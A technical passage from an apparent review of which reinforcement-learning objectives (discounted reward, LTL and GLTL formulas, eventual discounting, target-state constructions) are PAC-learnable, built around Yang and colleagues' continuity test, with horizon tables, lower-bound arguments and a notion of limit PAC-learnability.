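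### Scores that a program can compute

The learner needs to find H for each ε, but the definition of continuity gives no way to find it. Yang and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the theorem for computable objectives. An objective is computable if some program can read a run step by step and, for any n, output a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the score. The program must answer after reading finitely many steps of the run, so every computable objective is continuous. This version of the theorem bounds the number of computation steps as well as the number of samples.

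An appendix to the paper gives a method for finding the horizon. The method runs the program on every sequence of length H, for H = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first H for which the program never tries to read past the end of a sequence. Any two sequences that share their first H steps then produce the same output, so if the program is accurate to within ε/2, their scores differ by at most ε. The search always ends because each step has only finitely many possibilities.

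Yang and colleagues use this version to prove that three objectives are PAC-learnable: discounted reward machines, GLTL, and Bozkurt and colleagues' construction with two discount factors. For a reward machine, the program adds up the first H discounted rewards. The printed formula for H has a minor error: it divides by log₂ γ rounded up to a whole number, which is 0 for every γ between ½ and 1. Using the unrounded logarithm fixes the formula.

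For the construction with two discount factors, they assume that an oracle chooses the automaton's jumps with knowledge of the whole run. A real agent must choose them as it acts, but the conclusion still holds because one can treat jumps as actions in the product and use the same kind of truncation there.

### Is continuity necessary?

Continuity is sufficient for an objective to be learnable, but not necessary. Yang and colleagues consider the sequence abaabaaab…, in which each stretch of a's is one longer than the last. Their objective scores this sequence 0 and every other sequence 1. The objective is discontinuous because a run can follow the sequence for any number of steps and still score 1 by departing from it later.

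They argue that every policy scores 1, since no finite Markov chain produces the sequence with positive probability. This is true only of policies with finite memory. An agent that can choose the labels and count without limit could produce the sequence on purpose and score 0. The objective is still trivial to learn because every memoryless policy is optimal, so the learner needs no samples.

Yang's thesis adds a second example, which shows that computability is not necessary either. Adding an uncomputable constant to a learnable objective makes the objective uncomputable, but a learner can ignore the constant because it does not change the ranking of policies.

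Both examples are artificial. Yang knows of no objective in the literature that resembles them, and conjectures that the condition covers most, if not all, existing PAC-learnable objectives.

An LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is continuous. Its score is either 0 or 1, so for ε < 1 the definition of continuity requires the first H steps to determine whether the formula holds. The continuous formulas are therefore exactly the finitary ones, which are also the only PAC-learnable ones.

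The original lower bound extends to many other objectives, though none of these papers states the extension. Suppose a run ends by repeating some pattern forever. Suppose also that switching to a second repeating pattern, after any number of repetitions of the first, always raises the score by at least d, or always lowers it by at least d. We can then build the same pair of environments as for an uncommittable word. For any policy, the losses in the two environments add up to at least d, so if ε is below d/2, no policy is within ε of the best in both. The lower bound of log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples follows as before.

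The sequence abaabaaab… escapes this argument because it never settles into a repeating pattern.

### Sorting the objectives

The next table applies the test to the main objectives, with ε = 0.01 and scores between 0 and 1.

| Objective | Sufficient horizon | Runs at which the score jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary formula | the formula's own horizon | none |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.99 | 459 | none |
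| Strictly discounted G_λ F_λ goal, λ = 0.99 | 459 | none |
| GLTL formula G_θ F_θ goal, θ = 0.01 | about 660 | none |
| Two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.9999 | 46,050 | none |
| Eventual discounting, any γ | does not exist | those with finitely many visits |
| Target state, any ζ | does not exist | those with finitely many visits |
| F goal | does not exist | those that never visit the goal |
| G F_λ goal | does not exist | those with a longest gap between visits |
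| G_λ F goal | does not exist | those with finitely many visits |
| GF goal | does not exist | all |
| Limit-average reward, 1 per visit | does not exist | all |

The theorem shows that the first five objectives are PAC-learnable. The other seven each have a jump at a run that ends in a repeating pattern, so by the extended lower bound none of them is PAC-learnable. The test therefore correctly classifies every objective in the table.

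The horizon for the GLTL formula is far below the general bound of about 46,000 steps because the result is usually settled long before both operators expire together. It is settled once the inner operator expires at the same step as the outer one or later.

With two discount factors, the larger one determines the horizon. Raising it from 0.9999 to 0.999999 increases the horizon from 46,050 to about 4.6 million steps. If the larger factor equals 1, no finite horizon is enough, and the objective becomes eventual discounting.

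### Eventual discounting is not PAC-learnable

Eventual discounting, scaled by 1 − γ, gives a run that visits the goal N times a score of 1 − γᴺ. It fails the continuity test because the first visit can come arbitrarily late. A run that never visits the goal scores 0, while a run that first reaches it after a billion steps and then stays there scores 1.

Failing the test does not prove that an objective is unlearnable, so a separate argument is needed. The argument below uses only results from the cited papers, but it does not appear in any of them.

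Take the two three-state environments M₁ and M₂ from the original lower bound, and let only the good state count as the goal. An agent that reaches the good state visits the goal forever, for a return of 1/(1 − γ), and one that reaches the bad state has a return of 0. The value of every policy is therefore

V = (probability of reaching the good state) / (1 − γ).

This agrees with the bound that Voloshin and colleagues prove for eventual discounting. The failing runs here contain no visits, so the bound's error term is 0 and the scaled value equals the satisfaction probability.

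If a policy's value is within ε of the best, then its probability of reaching the good state is within (1 − γ)ε of the best. At γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100, and the original lower bound applies for every ε below 50. The bound does not depend on γ, and p can be arbitrarily small, so eventual discounting is not PAC-learnable at any fixed γ between 0 and 1.

With two discount factors, the same environments cause no difficulty because, as with ordinary discounting, a very late exit adds almost nothing to the value. Eventual discounting, by contrast, gives the best policy its full value however long the agent waits, so the learner has to find out which action is right.

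Hahn and colleagues' construction with a target state has the same problem. In the good state, the agent has probability 1 − ζ of reaching the target at each step, so it eventually gets there with probability 1. It never reaches the target from the bad state. The probability of reaching the target therefore equals the probability of reaching the good state for every ζ below 1, and the same lower bound applies.

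This contradicts a 2021 conjecture by Yang and colleagues that relaxed versions of LTL are PAC-learnable whenever their parameters are fixed. They based it on an analogy with discounted reward and were referring to the methods of Sadigh, Hahn, Hasanbeig and Bozkurt and their co-authors. The 2023 paper proves the conjecture for Bozkurt's method and states that the same proof works for the other three. Yang's thesis omits the conjecture but repeats the statement about the proof.

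The statement is correct for Sadigh's method, which uses ordinary discounting. It is wrong for the target construction, where the agent maximises an undiscounted probability of reaching a state. For Hasanbeig's method, the answer depends on whether the version discounts the steps between visits.

If a program counts only the visits in the first n steps of a run, the objective becomes continuous with horizon n. A learner can then have a PAC guarantee, but only for this new objective, which ignores everything after step n.

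### Objectives as limits of learnable ones

Yang's thesis also classifies objectives that fail the test. A computable objective needs no limit. Other objectives are limits of computable ones, and some need several limits, one inside another:

| Limits | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | discounted reward, finitary formulas |
| 1 | F goal; G ¬trap; limit-average reward; reach the goal and then retrace the path to the start |
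| 2 | GF goal; FG goal; repeat the trip to the goal and back forever |
| 3 | eventually begin to repeat this trip forever |

Yang gives the trips back along the same path as examples of tasks that LTL cannot express because the agent has to remember a path of any length.

Eventual discounting belongs in the second row because its score is the limit, as n grows, of 1 − γᴺ, where N counts the visits in the first n steps. In this sense it is simpler than GF goal, but like F goal it still needs one limit.

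Yang overstates the classification's scope by presenting it as universal, apart from objectives that depend on a constant that no program can compute. The theorem behind the classification builds all measurable functions by taking repeated limits, but some require infinitely many levels of limits. This does not affect LTL formulas, which never need more than two limits.

For objectives that need a limit, Yang proposes a weaker guarantee called limit PAC-learnability. It requires a sequence of PAC-learnable objectives whose scores converge in probability to the true score, under every policy in a fixed finite set. A learner can then work through the sequence, and from some unknown stage on, a nearly optimal policy for the current objective is also nearly optimal for the true one.

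Every objective that needs only one limit has this property. For GF goal, which needs two, the order of the limits matters. Consider the approximation

"each of the first n₁ steps is a visit to the goal or has a later visit among the first n₂ steps".

This formula is finitary. For GF goal, we have to let n₂ go to infinity first, and then n₁. If n₁ and n₂ are always equal, the formula only requires the finite run to end at the goal, as in LTLf, and the slow route's score never converges.

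Yang proves that the approximation works if n₂ grows faster than n₁, for example with n₁ = n and n₂ = n². The proof compares n₂ with M, the largest expected time an agent needs to return to the goal from any state, counting only the cases in which it does return. The chance that the agent returns too late for the formula is at most (1 + M)n₁/n₂, which is (1 + M)/n in this example.

In the two-route example, the slow route satisfies the approximation with probability 1 for every n ≥ 3. The fast route satisfies it with the same probability as it satisfies the earlier finitary formula with T = n. For b = 0.000001, that probability is still 99.5% at n = 5,000, so a learner with ε = 0.1 may keep returning the fast route for many more stages.

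This procedure also needs an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy within the chosen set at each stage. Yang points to an existing algorithm for learners that can sample a transition from any state. He leaves algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning, and for infinite sets such as randomised policies with finite memory, to future work.
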